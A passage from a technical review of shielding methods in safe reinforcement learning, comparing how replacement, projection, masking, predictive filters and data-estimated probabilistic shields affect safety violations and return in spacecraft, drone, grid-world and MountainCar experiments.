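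Members of the same group later tested PPO on a harder task in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024). They trained a spacecraft to photograph all sides of another while obeying rules on speed, distance, direction, temperature and battery charge. They used a barrier-based shield, 10 seeds and 5 million steps per agent. Shielded agents inspected almost everything from the start of training, because the shield kept them from crashing, drifting away or running out of power. Unshielded agents at first inspected very little.

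The shielded agents' early advantage did not last. Both groups learned to complete the task, but the shielded agents ended with a slightly lower reward, 2.02 against 2.15. They used about 16 metres per second of manoeuvring capacity, a standard measure of fuel, while the unshielded agents used 11. Under the task's fuel penalty, that difference accounts for about four-fifths of the gap in reward. Shielding also reduced violations from 4.7% of steps to 0.2%. Dunlap and colleagues tested each policy only in the configuration it had trained in, so the result doesn't show whether agents came to depend on the shield. The comparison also includes only PPO, so it doesn't answer the question about SAC.

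### Reward design and safe exploration

Hamilton and colleagues consider reward design more important than safe exploration. In their experiments, agents trained with a penalty and no shield were consistently among the best, and adding a penalty made learning curves higher and steadier with or without a shield. They recommend training with a penalty alone, or with both a shield and a penalty if the agent has to stay safe while it learns.

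The ranking depends partly on the performance measure. The test return includes the same penalties that the penalised agents had trained on, so those agents were bound to score better on it. Success rates are a more neutral measure, and by that measure the better method varied by task. With the shield off, agents trained with only the explicit simplex shield succeeded more often than the penalty-only agents from the same comparison in 2D docking (83% against 68%), but less often in 3D docking (55% against 89%).

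The penalty also had an unfair advantage, because seven of the eight docking shields either did not reliably enforce the speed limit or, in one case, made docking almost impossible. A fair comparison between penalties and safe exploration needs shields that keep the agent safe and still let it do the task. The 2D implicit simplex shield came closest. In that setup, agents trained with only the penalty docked in 93% of tests with the shield off, compared with 34% for agents trained with only the shield.

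SAC's docking results also show the limits of penalties. In 2D docking with the explicit simplex comparison, a penalty cut SAC's speeding from 375 to 18 steps per episode, but the agents docked in only 0.5% of tests. They had learned to avoid the penalty without learning the task. Hamilton and colleagues take this as further proof that the whole reward has to suit the task. That is reasonable, but it applies to rewards in general and does not show that a good reward can replace a shield, since an agent learns from a penalty only after a violation.

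## Shields compared on continuous-control benchmarks

When an agent chooses among a few discrete actions, such as four compass directions, a shield can remove the unsafe ones. In continuous control, an action such as a motor command can take any value in a range, so a shield that rejects one has infinitely many safe alternatives, and the one it picks becomes part of the agent's experience. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) classifies shields by how they correct an action and compares three kinds on the same tasks.

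### Replacement, projection and masking

Suppose a motor accepts commands from −10 to 10, only those from −4 to 6 are currently safe, and the agent proposes 8. A replacement shield discards the proposal and substitutes another safe command, such as −2, which it can pick at random from the safe range or take from a backup policy. A projection shield solves an optimisation problem to find the safe command nearest to the proposal, which here is 6.

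Masking restricts the agent's choice in advance. Krasowski and colleagues do this by scaling the agent's whole range of commands to fit the safe range. Their formula needs both ranges to have the same centre, so in this example it can use only the commands from −4 to 4, and every proposal a becomes 0.4a. The proposal of 8 becomes 3.2, but a proposal of 5, which was already safe, also shrinks to 2.

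The last column of the table shows what happens if an untrained agent proposes every command from −10 to 10 equally often.

| Correction | Proposal of 8 | Proposal of 5 | Commands the motor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Anything from −4 to 6 | 5 | Spread evenly from −4 to 6 |
| Replacement by backup policy | −2 | 5 | Half are exactly −2 |
| Projection | 6 | 5 | 30% are exactly −4 and 20% exactly 6 |
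| Masking | 3.2 | 2 | Spread evenly from −4 to 4 |

Projection therefore concentrates half of the agent's early experience on the two edges of the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that an edge command often leads to a state with few safe commands, so several unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with almost no choice. Random replacement explores the safe range evenly but makes it harder for the agent to use what it has learned. If 6 is the best command, the shield replaces a proposal of 6.1 with a random safe command. With masking, the agent never tries anything between 4 and 6, so it could not discover that 6 is best.

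### One safety model, five learning algorithms

The benchmark's two tasks are balancing a pendulum and keeping a simulated quadrotor hovering at a fixed point while random disturbances push it in a vertical plane. For each task, Krasowski and colleagues computed a set of states from which a controller can keep the system safe despite any disturbance within known bounds. All the shields tested on a task used the same set, so no shield had a better safety model than the others.

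The agents were trained with continuous PPO, SAC and TD3, and with versions of PPO and deep Q-learning (DQN) that choose from a fixed list of commands. Each combination had ten runs, which lasted 200,000 steps for the quadrotor. The table gives final test results on the quadrotor for agents that were not penalized when the shield corrected them. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Score, no shield | Violation rate, no shield | Score, random replacement | Interventions, random replacement | Score, projection | Interventions, projection |
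|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | 94% | −0.39 | 23% | −0.31 | 47% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | 0% | −0.13 | 2% | −0.34 | 46% |
| TD3 | −0.90 | 95% | −0.19 | 12% | −0.25 | 26% |
| SAC | −0.88 | 96% | −0.15 | 5% | −0.20 | 52% |

No shielded agent broke the safety rule. Averaged over these four algorithms and DQN, random replacement scored −0.18 and intervened in 8% of steps, while projection scored −0.24 and intervened in 37%. But the ranking changed with the algorithm. Projection did better than random replacement for continuous PPO. Masking produced the best TD3 agent, at −0.16, but one of the worst continuous PPO agents, at −0.43. The pendulum was too easy to separate the methods, with every TD3 variant, shielded or not, scoring between −0.07 and −0.09.

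Krasowski and colleagues report that unshielded TD3 converged much faster in training than the other baselines, but in the final tests it broke the safety rule about 95% of the time and had the lowest score in the table. They do not explain the discrepancy. The comparisons between shields are therefore more reliable than the apparent gains of 0.5 or more over having no shield.

In training, the shielded agents converged at least as fast as the unshielded ones and performed better at the start. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a smaller set of actions is quicker to explore, though they too accept that unsafe actions can be informative.

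A constant penalty for each correction improved the average score with both replacement and projection. Discrete PPO with projection showed the clearest gain, with its score rising from −0.34 to −0.24 and its interventions falling from 46% of steps to 2%. SAC hardly changed. Training on the executed action instead of the proposed one helped with projection but hurt with replacement, especially for PPO.

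Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless engineers already have a suitable controller or barrier function to build it from. Small numerical errors can leave the projection's optimisation problem without a solution, so a projection shield still needs a fallback. Projection also intervened more often and took more work to implement. They found replacement by a backup policy, combined with a penalty, simple to build and among the best performers. They know of no efficient method for continuous masking that handles safe ranges of arbitrary shape.

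### Training through a predictive filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a form of projection that looks further ahead. Their filter for the figure-of-eight task repeats four steps, 50 times a second:

1. The agent proposes a thrust for each of the drone's four rotors.
2. The filter predicts the drone's motion over the next 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, with a margin for the largest prediction error the researchers had measured.
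3. It searches for a sequence of commands that keeps the drone within its limits and ends in a region where a simple controller can keep it safe indefinitely. Among such sequences, it prefers one that starts close to the agent's proposal.
4. It sends only the first command to the rotors.

The researchers allowed the filter to exceed the limits slightly, with a large penalty in its calculation, so that the search always had a solution. This is why violations remained in about 0.2% of training steps.

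They tested three changes to ordinary PPO training, in every combination and with five runs each. One was to filter the agent's actions. Another was to penalise corrections, which changed the reward at each step to

exp(−2d²) − α‖u − u′‖²

where d is the drone's distance from its reference position, u the proposed command, u′ the corrected one and α the weight of the penalty. The third was to start each episode safely, by drawing random starting states until the filter found one from which it could plan a safe sequence.

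The paper charts the separate effects but describes only their direction. Starting episodes safely sped up learning and considerably improved the final return with the filter on. The penalty also raised that return, by an amount that depended on the penalty's weight, and reduced violations. Filtering almost eliminated violations, especially when episodes also started safely. The paper does not attribute a higher return to filtering alone, so the full method's gains are not evidence that blocking actions by itself produces a better policy.

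Combining all three changes gave the highest return and the fastest learning. The 2.5-fold saving in steps described earlier is smaller against a stronger baseline. The fastest-learning agent trained with a violation penalty needed 1.8 times as many steps as the fastest filtered agent to pass a return of 200.

The researchers repeated the comparison on a Crazyflie, a real drone weighing a few dozen grams, which had to fly a flat figure of eight twice in 15 seconds. They trained the agents in simulation and flew each policy five times. The table gives the best result in each category with the filter on.

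| Training | Simulated task (maximum 250) | Real drone (maximum 375) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 263.5 |
| No filter, violation penalty | 210.3 | 311.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty and safe starts | 214.1 | 316.1 |

The full method beat plain training by 7% in simulation and 20% on the real drone. Its advantage over training with a violation penalty was less than 2% in both cases, so on the real drone the penalty alone recovered most of the return that plain training lost. But with only the penalty, 14% of training steps still had a violation, compared with 6% for the filtered agents that flew best.

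### Attaching a filter after training

An agent trained without a filter can perform badly when used with one, because its commands no longer have the effects they had in training. In the simulated task, the unfiltered agent learned to follow the path beyond the permitted space. With the filter attached, the agent steered the drone towards the boundary, the filter turned it back, and the agent steered outwards again to return to the path. Control engineers call this rapid back-and-forth "chattering".

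Attaching the filter reduced the plain agent's return from 222.1 to 200.2. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the agent had earned part of its original return by flying where it was not allowed. Agents trained with all three changes reached 214.1 under the same filter, so training recovered roughly 14 of the 22 points lost.

The measured commands fit this explanation. Under the filter, the plain agent's commands changed at a rate of 16.4 on the paper's scale, compared with 7.5 for the best filtered agent. Training with a violation penalty of 0.1 instead of a filter again had a similar effect. That agent's rate was 4.7, probably because it had learned to stay away from the boundary and so seldom triggered the filter.

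The effect was larger on the real drone. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest this is because its motion was harder to predict. The filter therefore needed a wider safety margin, which increased the difference between flying with and without it.

### Comparisons with constrained learning

Constrained learning takes a different approach to safety. The environment reports a cost for each violation, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return whose expected cost stays within a limit d. A common version, the Lagrangian method, maximises

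J − λ(C − d)

where J is the expected return, C the expected cost and λ a penalty weight. Training raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Another version, constrained policy optimization (CPO), restricts each policy update so that the expected cost should stay within the limit. Neither blocks any action.

*ProSh*, which gives the agent a risk budget and a learned estimate of future cost, competes with these methods directly because it needs no model of the environment. Its shield works on probabilities. Suppose the remaining budget is 10, the agent's proposal has an expected future cost of 14, and the safest known action has one of 4. Ignoring discounting, the shield makes the agent take the safest action with probability

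(14 − 10) / (14 − 4) = 0.4

and follow its own proposal the rest of the time, so that the expected cost is exactly 10. This is a kind of replacement by a backup policy, but it happens only as often as the budget requires. It limits the average cost and does not rule out individual violations.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three runs each. Two tasks reward a simulated robot for running or hopping fast and assign a cost of 1 to each step above a speed limit. The other four are versions of the Circle and Goal tasks for a car or a simpler robot, and they assign a cost of 1 to each step in a forbidden area. The baselines were two Lagrangian versions of TD3, one of which adjusts its penalty with a standard feedback controller (PID), and three on-policy methods: CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Saute.

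| Task | Cost limit | Cost of ProSh | Return of ProSh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 10 | Within the limit throughout | Above all three on-policy methods, similar to PID |
| Hopper | 10 | Within the limit throughout | Below PPO-Saute, similar to CPO and FOCOPS |
| Point Circle | 10 | Within the limit after a few steps | Above PPO-Saute, similar to CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car Circle | 10 | Within the limit after a few steps | Above PPO-Saute, very slightly below CPO and FOCOPS |
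| Point Goal | 5 | Below the limit on average, but not reliably | Below CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car Goal | 5 | Below the limit on average, but not reliably | Slightly below CPO and FOCOPS |

CPO and FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit in all six tasks, so their higher returns in the last three rows came partly from risks that ProSh avoided. The Lagrangian methods also exceeded it, except for the PID version on the half-cheetah. PPO-Saute stayed within the limit most reliably, but it earned almost no return in the two Goal tasks. ProSh therefore balanced return and safety better in most tasks, though its returns were not generally higher.

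ProSh's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It bounds the expected cost by roughly the starting budget plus 2Δ / (1 − γ), where Δ is the largest error in the learned cost estimate and γ is the discount factor for costs. The experiments used γ = 0.995, so the extra term is 400Δ. An error of 0.01 would add 4 to the bound, making it nearly double the cost limit in the Goal tasks.

The earlier budget-based shield uses exact information about the dangers instead of a learned estimate, and its tests used discrete actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared PPO under this shield with CPO and Lagrangian PPO in four grid worlds, a version of PAC-MAN and a media-streaming task. The shielded agents stayed within the risk limit throughout training and earned clearly more reward in every task. CPO and Lagrangian PPO mostly learned to respect the limit but did not find a good policy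 within it.

The streaming task suggests why. The agent fills a buffer with a fast or a slow action and loses a point whenever the buffer is empty. It may use the fast action at most 20 times in a 40-step episode, and the probability of exceeding that limit must be at most 0.1%. Training lasted about 625 episodes (25,000 steps), so an agent with a violation rate of exactly 0.1% would on average see fewer than one violation. A constrained learner therefore has too little experience to distinguish being just within the 0.1% limit from being far within it. The shield computes the risk from its model and lets the agent use nearly all of the permitted risk. The comparison therefore largely reflects the shield's access to a model of the risk, which the constrained learner has to estimate.

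Other evidence on the two approaches is more limited. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried CPO on the quadrotor, but it did not converge. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall, 2024) extends approximate model-based shielding to Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, and reports that two penalties applied directly to the policy update made convergence more stable.

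### Task, filter or tuning

Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection, while the drone filter, a form of projection, worked well. These findings conflict less than they seem to. The drone agents used continuous PPO, the only algorithm in the quadrotor table for which projection beat random replacement. They also received a penalty for corrections, which Krasowski and colleagues recommend for projection in particular, and the filter's softened limits avoided the failed searches that had caused problems in the earlier benchmark. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did not test replacement, so it might have worked even better.

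Results also differ on which replacement actions work best. Krasowski and colleagues report that Ceusters and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-energy Management Systems with Known Constraint Functions*, got better performance from a backup policy than from random safe actions. In Krasowski and colleagues' own quadrotor tests without a penalty, random actions did better for three of the four algorithms in the table. The results probably differ because the filters do, since a backup policy that happens to suit the task gives the agent good examples, while one that only keeps the system safe keeps giving it the same unhelpful example.

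Differences in learning speed seem to come mainly from the task. A quadrotor learning to hover earns little reward far from its target, so a shield that keeps it out of unsafe states also keeps it near the target. In the grid worlds with lava, safety and reward conflicted, and the shield slowed learning. The Goal tasks have a milder form of this conflict, since hazards may lie on the direct path to the goal. ProSh earned less reward than CPO on these tasks, whereas Oh and colleagues' filters matched an unfiltered agent's return on their version of Goal.

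Tuning has more influence on the size of the reported gains. On the real drone, adding a penalty to the baseline reduced the filter's advantage from 20% to less than 2%. In *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a master's thesis from Saarland University, Sauer (2025) likewise found that either shields or constrained learning can work better depending on the task, and that settings can greatly affect the balance between return and safety. Tuning may also have affected the ProSh comparison, because the baselines used a standard software library's default settings, while the learning rate of ProSh's main policy varied a hundredfold across the six tasks.

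## Shields estimated from data

Most of the shields described so far rely on known probabilities. If engineers know an action's possible outcomes but not their probabilities, the shield must use estimates, which can be badly wrong when they are based on few observations.

### From counts to intervals

The basic method is to count outcomes. If a drone hits the wall on 37 of 185 flights past a corner, the estimated risk of a crash is 20% per flight past it. A common statistical method gives a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 30% for the true risk.

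*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Brorholt and colleagues, uses this range to show how much depends on the way a shield treats uncertainty. Suppose the risk threshold is 20%. A robust shield assumes the worst case, 30%, and blocks the action. An optimistic shield assumes the best case, 10%, and allows it. (Heck and colleagues also call some shields optimistic, but they mean a shield that assumes the agent would have acted safely on paths it did not take.)

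To calculate risk over several steps, the shield picks the worst or best probabilities that fit inside the intervals and add up to 1 at every step. Small uncertainties accumulate, so a worst-case risk of 0.1% per step grows to about 9.5% over 100 steps.

The width of an interval depends on the statistical method as well as the amount of data. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin on either side of the estimate of

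√( ln(2/τ) / 2N )

where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action and τ is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true value. Halving the margin takes four times as many tries. The Clopper–Pearson interval takes more work to compute but is much narrower for rare events. Linearly updating intervals, which Brorholt and colleagues use by default, start wide and shrink with each observation, but they carry no statistical guarantee. If such an interval starts out as 0 to 1, then with the default settings its two ends after k failures in N tries are

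k / (10 + N) and (10 + k) / (10 + N)

The table shows how many accident-free tries each method requires before a robust shield with a 5% threshold allows an action that could cause an immediate violation. The last column is for a world with 64 states, four actions and three possible outcomes per action, where all 768 intervals must be correct at once with 90% confidence.

| Interval | Tries needed, one probability at 95% confidence | Tries needed, 768 probabilities at 90% confidence |
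|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 738 | 1,928 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 72 | 188 |
| Linearly updating (no guarantee) | 190 | 190 |

Two shields with the same threshold and data can therefore differ greatly in strictness. Counting also requires the agent to visit the same states many times, so researchers usually train neural safety critics instead for camera images and other rich observations.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

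In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recorded episodes and does not act during training. A shield therefore cannot prevent accidents or improve the data, and any benefit must come from restricting which policies the algorithm may choose.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) tested this in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* with two algorithms that try to improve on the baseline policy, which is the policy that produced the data. SPIBB copies the baseline policy wherever an action appears only a few times in the dataset and optimises the rest. DUIPI lowers the value of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. They built a robust shield from the dataset with Hoeffding intervals and removed the actions it blocked from both the baseline and the improved policy. If the threshold is achievable everywhere, there is at least a 90% probability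 that every action the shield allows is truly within the threshold.

They used four tasks:

- Random worlds have 50 states, five of which are traps.
- In Wet Chicken, a boat earns more the closer it drifts to the edge of a waterfall.
- Frozen Lake is a slippery 8×8 grid with holes.
- The largest task is a PAC-MAN maze with two ghosts and 117,649 states.

The threshold was 1% in PAC-MAN and 20% elsewhere. The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average return and the average of the 10 worst runs.

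With small datasets, the shielded algorithms consistently got higher returns than the unshielded ones. With large datasets, the two mostly reached similar returns, so the shield did not stop the algorithms from learning near-optimal policies. The shield raised returns more in the worst runs than on average. In PAC-MAN, the 10 worst shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

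In Frozen Lake, the shield's early advantage came from avoiding losses rather than finding the goal sooner. Entering a hole gives a negative reward and reaching the goal a positive one. When data were scarce, neither the shielded nor the unshielded policies reached the goal. The shielded policies avoided the holes and had returns just above zero, while the unshielded policies fell into them.

Some of this advantage probably came from the shield being given the set of possible transitions, whereas SPIBB estimates its model from the recorded transitions alone. With little data, the intervals are often so wide that no action meets the threshold, and the shield then allows only actions whose worst-case risk is close to the lowest available. It can still favour a move that cannot lead into a hole over one that can, even if neither appears in the data.

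A fixed threshold also becomes more lenient as the dataset grows. Galesloot and colleagues found that the shielded baseline policies sometimes got worse with more data. Narrower intervals lowered the worst-case risks, so more actions passed the threshold, and the partly random baseline policies then took them. A 20% threshold is stricter when estimates include a wide safety margin than when they are accurate, so no single value suited both small and large datasets.

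### Updating the shield during exploration

When the agent explores, its own experience can supply the data. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, had already alternated between learning a model and computing a shield from it. Brorholt and colleagues studied a simpler case, in which the possible transitions are known and only their probabilities are missing, and tested it much more extensively. Their method repeats four steps:

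1. Turn the counts collected so far into intervals.
2. Compute a shield from the intervals. By default it is robust, with a threshold of 5% and a lookahead horizon of 100 steps.
3. Train the agent for 1,000 episodes. In 95% of steps it takes the best action the shield allows, and in the other 5% it takes a random action, which the shield does not check.
4. Add the new observations to the counts.

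If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

| World | States | Task | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep a vertical distance from a passing plane | The other plane changes altitude at random |
| Antlion | 400 | Walk round a predator to reach a goal | Slipping towards the predator, more often when close to it |
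| Sinkholes | 400 | Reach one of several goals with different rewards | Slipping into a hole |
| Crossroads | 202 | Choose one of two roads and follow it for 100 steps | Slipping into an unsafe state on the better-paid road |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well | Falling into the well |

The researchers ran each of 21 configurations 100 times. They compared an agent using the adaptive shield with an unshielded agent penalised for violations and an agent whose shield had the exact probabilities. In most worlds, the two shielded agents had about the same number of violations during training. The unshielded agent generally had more, especially in Crossroads and Gravity, where frequent rewards outweighed the penalty.

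The first update improved the estimated probabilities most. Later updates mainly refined the estimates for transitions on the agent's usual routes, where accuracy matters for the policy. Estimating every transition well would have required the agent to try dangerous actions repeatedly.

### How strictness can prevent the data that would relax it

A robust shield treats an action it has little data about like one with a proven high risk. It therefore blocks the action, and the agent never collects the data that would show the action to be safe.

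Suppose an action has a true risk of 1% and the threshold is 5%. With the linearly updating interval, the agent must try the action about 240 times before the upper end falls below 5%, but an agent that always obeys the shield never tries a blocked action. The unchecked random moves are meant to provide these tries, but they are rare. With four actions, each is chosen at random in only 1.25% of visits to a state, so 240 tries take about 19,000 visits. Some harmless actions may therefore stay blocked throughout training.

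An optimistic shield instead allows an untried action until the lower end of the interval exceeds 5%, which happens if the agent has one accident in its first nine tries. It needs far fewer observations to reach a decision, but it cannot block the action until the agent has had at least one accident.

The researchers mapped how often agents visited each cell in one Antlion run of 10,000 episodes. The unshielded agent and the agent with the exact shield both moved freely around their main route. Agents with robust interval shields reached the goal along a few narrow paths, while an agent whose shield used single estimates instead of intervals hardly left the starting area. Single estimates can be stricter than intervals because the researchers combined the observed counts with a strong initial assumption that all outcomes are equally likely, which makes a rare accident look common until the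 agent has many observations.

The second is a drop in reward in Antlion, Sinkholes and Gravity after 1,000 episodes, when the shield first changed. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the initial shield classified nearly every action as unsafe, so it mostly relied on its fallback rule. The first update changed the shield so much that the agent had to adapt as if to a new environment. The initial shield was probably less restrictive than its pessimistic estimates suggest, since the fallback rule allows all actions when their estimated risks are equal. Rewards recovered over time.

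One experiment directly tested exploration outside the shield by limiting random moves to allowed actions. With this limit, the agent stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. In some worlds this made no significant difference to the return, because the first route was good enough. In Antlion and Gravity, it kept the agent from finding better routes. Unchecked random moves can therefore help the agent find better routes, but they also mean that the shield does not guarantee safety during training.

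The timing of updates also matters because an early shield is based on little data and then influences which data the agent collects next. In Antlion, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced the return from 6.06 to −10.74 and raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.0% to 9.7%. In Sinkholes, the more frequent updates raised the return from 57.93 to 78.71 and the share of unsafe episodes from 3.6% to 5.4%. The goals in Sinkholes are far apart, so the result depends heavily on which route the agent finds. Brorholt and colleagues found no update interval that worked best in every environment.

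### The price of strictness

Crossroads tests a single choice, between a safe road and a dangerous one with a higher reward. The unshielded agent took the higher-reward road and got a return of 9.57, but 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With the default shield, the agent took the safe road and got a return of 5.12, with no unsafe episodes. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield made no difference. Most of the danger is probably near the end of the higher-reward road. If it were spread evenly, the risk would exceed 5% within about 10 steps, and even a short lookahead would detect it.

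In Gravity, later checkpoints are riskier to visit, and the agent can leave early through an exit. The result there changed gradually with the horizon.

| Shield in Gravity | Return | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Estimated, 6 steps | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Estimated, 25 steps | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| Estimated, 50 steps | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Estimated, 100 steps | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Estimated, 200 steps | 1.24 | 1.5% |
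| Exact probabilities, 100 steps | 19.86 | 4.5% |

These returns evidently leave out the penalty for violations, since the agent that almost always crashed has the highest one.

The first improvements in safety reduced return the least. Going from 6 to 50 steps lowered return by about 0.15 points for each percentage point of unsafe episodes avoided. The loss rose to about 1.2 points between 50 and 100 steps, and to about 2.8 points between 100 and 200.

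With the same horizon and threshold, the exact shield (last row) was almost as safe as the estimated one and allowed more than twice the return. The default shield loses 22 points compared with no shield. About 10 of those are lost to enforcing safety at this threshold, and the other 12 or so were avoidable, because they are lost to not knowing the probabilities. A long lookahead increases this avoidable loss, because the uncertainty of each step adds to the total.

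Stricter shields did not always reduce return this much. From the shortest horizon to the longest, return fell only from 6.42 to 5.33 in Antlion and rose from 48.50 to 57.18 in Sinkholes. The share of unsafe episodes stayed between 3% and 5% in both worlds. Both have a safe route to a good reward, whereas in Gravity the most valuable checkpoints are the most dangerous. MiniGridSafe's lava crossing also has such a route, and a threshold ten times stricter worked well there too.

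### Why robust shields were not always safer

In Aircraft, about 8.3% of episodes were unsafe under the default shield, despite its 5% threshold. Brorholt and colleagues found that robust shields did not always lead to safer policies than optimistic shields did, because robust shields can keep the agent on the first tolerable route it finds.

Suppose a shield uses linearly updating intervals, and the agent has tried one manoeuvre 1,000 times, with 80 failures. The upper end of that manoeuvre's interval is 90/1,010, or 8.9%. A second manoeuvre has a true risk of 2%, but the agent has tried it only 20 times, without a failure, so its upper end is 10/30, or 33%. Neither upper end meets the threshold, so the shield applies its fallback rule and allows only the first manoeuvre, although it is four times as dangerous. Each further use then narrows only the first manoeuvre's interval.

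An optimistic shield would block the first manoeuvre, whose range starts at 7.9%, and allow the second. Its advantage is that the agent can test alternatives until there is evidence against them. In Aircraft, the problem was especially likely because the other plane's random movements take a lot of data to learn, and the shield relied mostly on its fallback rule.

If the intervals are correct, a robust shield guarantees that the true risk is no higher than its estimate, but it doesn't identify the safest action. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making it stricter, but they have not tested this.

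### Collecting the data before training

Engineers with a suitable simulator can avoid the circular problem by sampling every action in every state before the agent starts learning. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* takes this approach. It replaces the exact probabilities in the risk-budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues with Clopper–Pearson intervals, and guarantees with 95% confidence that the total risk stays within the limit.

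The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. They trained agents with PPO on two versions each of PAC-MAN, a media-streaming task and a grid world with bombs. For comparison, they built shields from the exact probabilities and from observed frequencies with no safety margin.

With few samples, the robust shields kept agents well within the risk limit but reduced their return. As the number of samples grew, the return approached that of agents with the exact shield. Shields built from observed frequencies often allowed a high return but frequently let agents exceed the risk limit when samples were few or moderate. This is expected with small samples. If an action has a 1% chance of causing an accident, 50 tries will produce no accident about 60% of the time, and a shield based on frequencies will then treat the action as perfectly safe.

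The comparison uses three training runs per setting and the small number of test episodes mentioned earlier, so it can reveal only large failures. The limits were also loose in some tasks. The slippery version of PAC-MAN allowed the agent a 50% risk of meeting the ghost. Even with that limit, the researchers could not construct a robust shield from the smallest samples, because no policy met the limit in the worst case.

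Estimating a shield can take a lot of data. The bomb world has 225 cells and five actions, so 20,000 samples of each combination come to 22.5 million simulated steps, none of which count as training. The shield needs still more information if engineers do not know which transitions are possible. No amount of sampling can prove that an accident is impossible. After 100 tries without one, for example, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval still includes risks of up to 3.6%. The researchers therefore assume a minimum probability for every possible transition and sample until they are unlikely to have missed one.

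This method suits a simulator that can start in any state. A physical robot has to reach each state first, and sampling a dangerous action thousands of times would cause the accidents the shield is supposed to prevent.

### Enlarging a small safe region

Another approach starts with a small region known to be safe and enlarges it as data arrive. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe region as a set of states from which the agent can, with high probability, stay inside the set for a given number of steps. The shield allows only actions that meet this requirement.

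Some methods reduce the need for repeated visits to each state by assuming that transition probabilities depend linearly on known features of the state and action. Experience in one state then improves the estimates for similar states. If the assumption is wrong, the guarantees no longer hold.

In each update, the agent explores under the current shield, and the algorithm uses the accumulated data to propose a new safe region. The algorithm then checks the proposal against fresh data and adopts it only if it passes and contains the old region. Fresh data is necessary because an algorithm that searches for a large safe region tends to select one where random errors make the danger look small, and checking it against the same data would repeat those errors.

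Collecting fresh data brings back part of the circular problem. The statistical argument holds only if the policy that collects the data does not depend on the learner or the current shield. The current shield therefore cannot protect these runs, although a shield fixed in advance could.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a version of MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Leaving a set range of positions and speeds counted as a violation. They trained agents with deep Q-learning and SARSA, using 30 random seeds for each condition.

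| Algorithm | Shield | Runs without a violation | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | No | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Deep Q-learning | Yes | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | No | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA | Yes | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The shield eliminated violations with both algorithms. SARSA succeeded less often with the shield, which Hashimoto and colleagues attribute to the shield being conservative near the edge of the safe region, since the car needs vigorous movements to gain speed. Their explanation is plausible, but deep Q-learning succeeded more often with the same shield, and with 30 runs per condition, differences of three and five runs could both be due to chance.

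## Agents that stall or cannot finish the task under a shield

In the MountainCar test by Hashimoto and colleagues, a third of the shielded SARSA agents broke no safety rule but never reached the goal. Standing still is safe in most tasks, so a shield can work as intended while the agent makes no progress. Most shields enforce only safety, and not the property control engineers call liveness. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) defines safety as never leaving a set of safe states and liveness as eventually settling at a desired state.

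### An obstacle between the robot and its goal

Suppose a round pillar stands directly between a robot and its goal, and the robot starts 2 metres from the pillar's surface. Its policy drives straight at the goal. A barrier-based shield with the same setting as in the earlier wall example (α = 0.5 per second) lets the robot approach at 1 metre per second at first, but at only 5 centimetres per second once the gap is 10 centimetres. After 10 seconds the gap is about 1.3 centimetres. The robot never gets past the pillar, because when the policy's command points straight at the pillar, the closest safe command is only a slower version of it.

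A real robot is seldom perfectly lined up. Suppose it reaches the pillar 10 centimetres to one side of the centre line, and its policy proposes a speed in each direction of 1 metre per second for every metre left to cover. The proposed velocity is then about 4.5 metres per second forwards and 0.1 sideways, towards the line. The shield blocks motion into the pillar but lets the robot slide along the curved surface, which turns the forward command into about 0.3 metres per second away from the line. This is faster than the sideways motion towards the line, so the robot slips round the pillar.

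If the policy corrects sideways errors six times as strongly, a small push no longer frees the robot. The pull towards the line is then 0.6 metres per second against 0.3 outwards, so the robot slides back to the middle and stays there.

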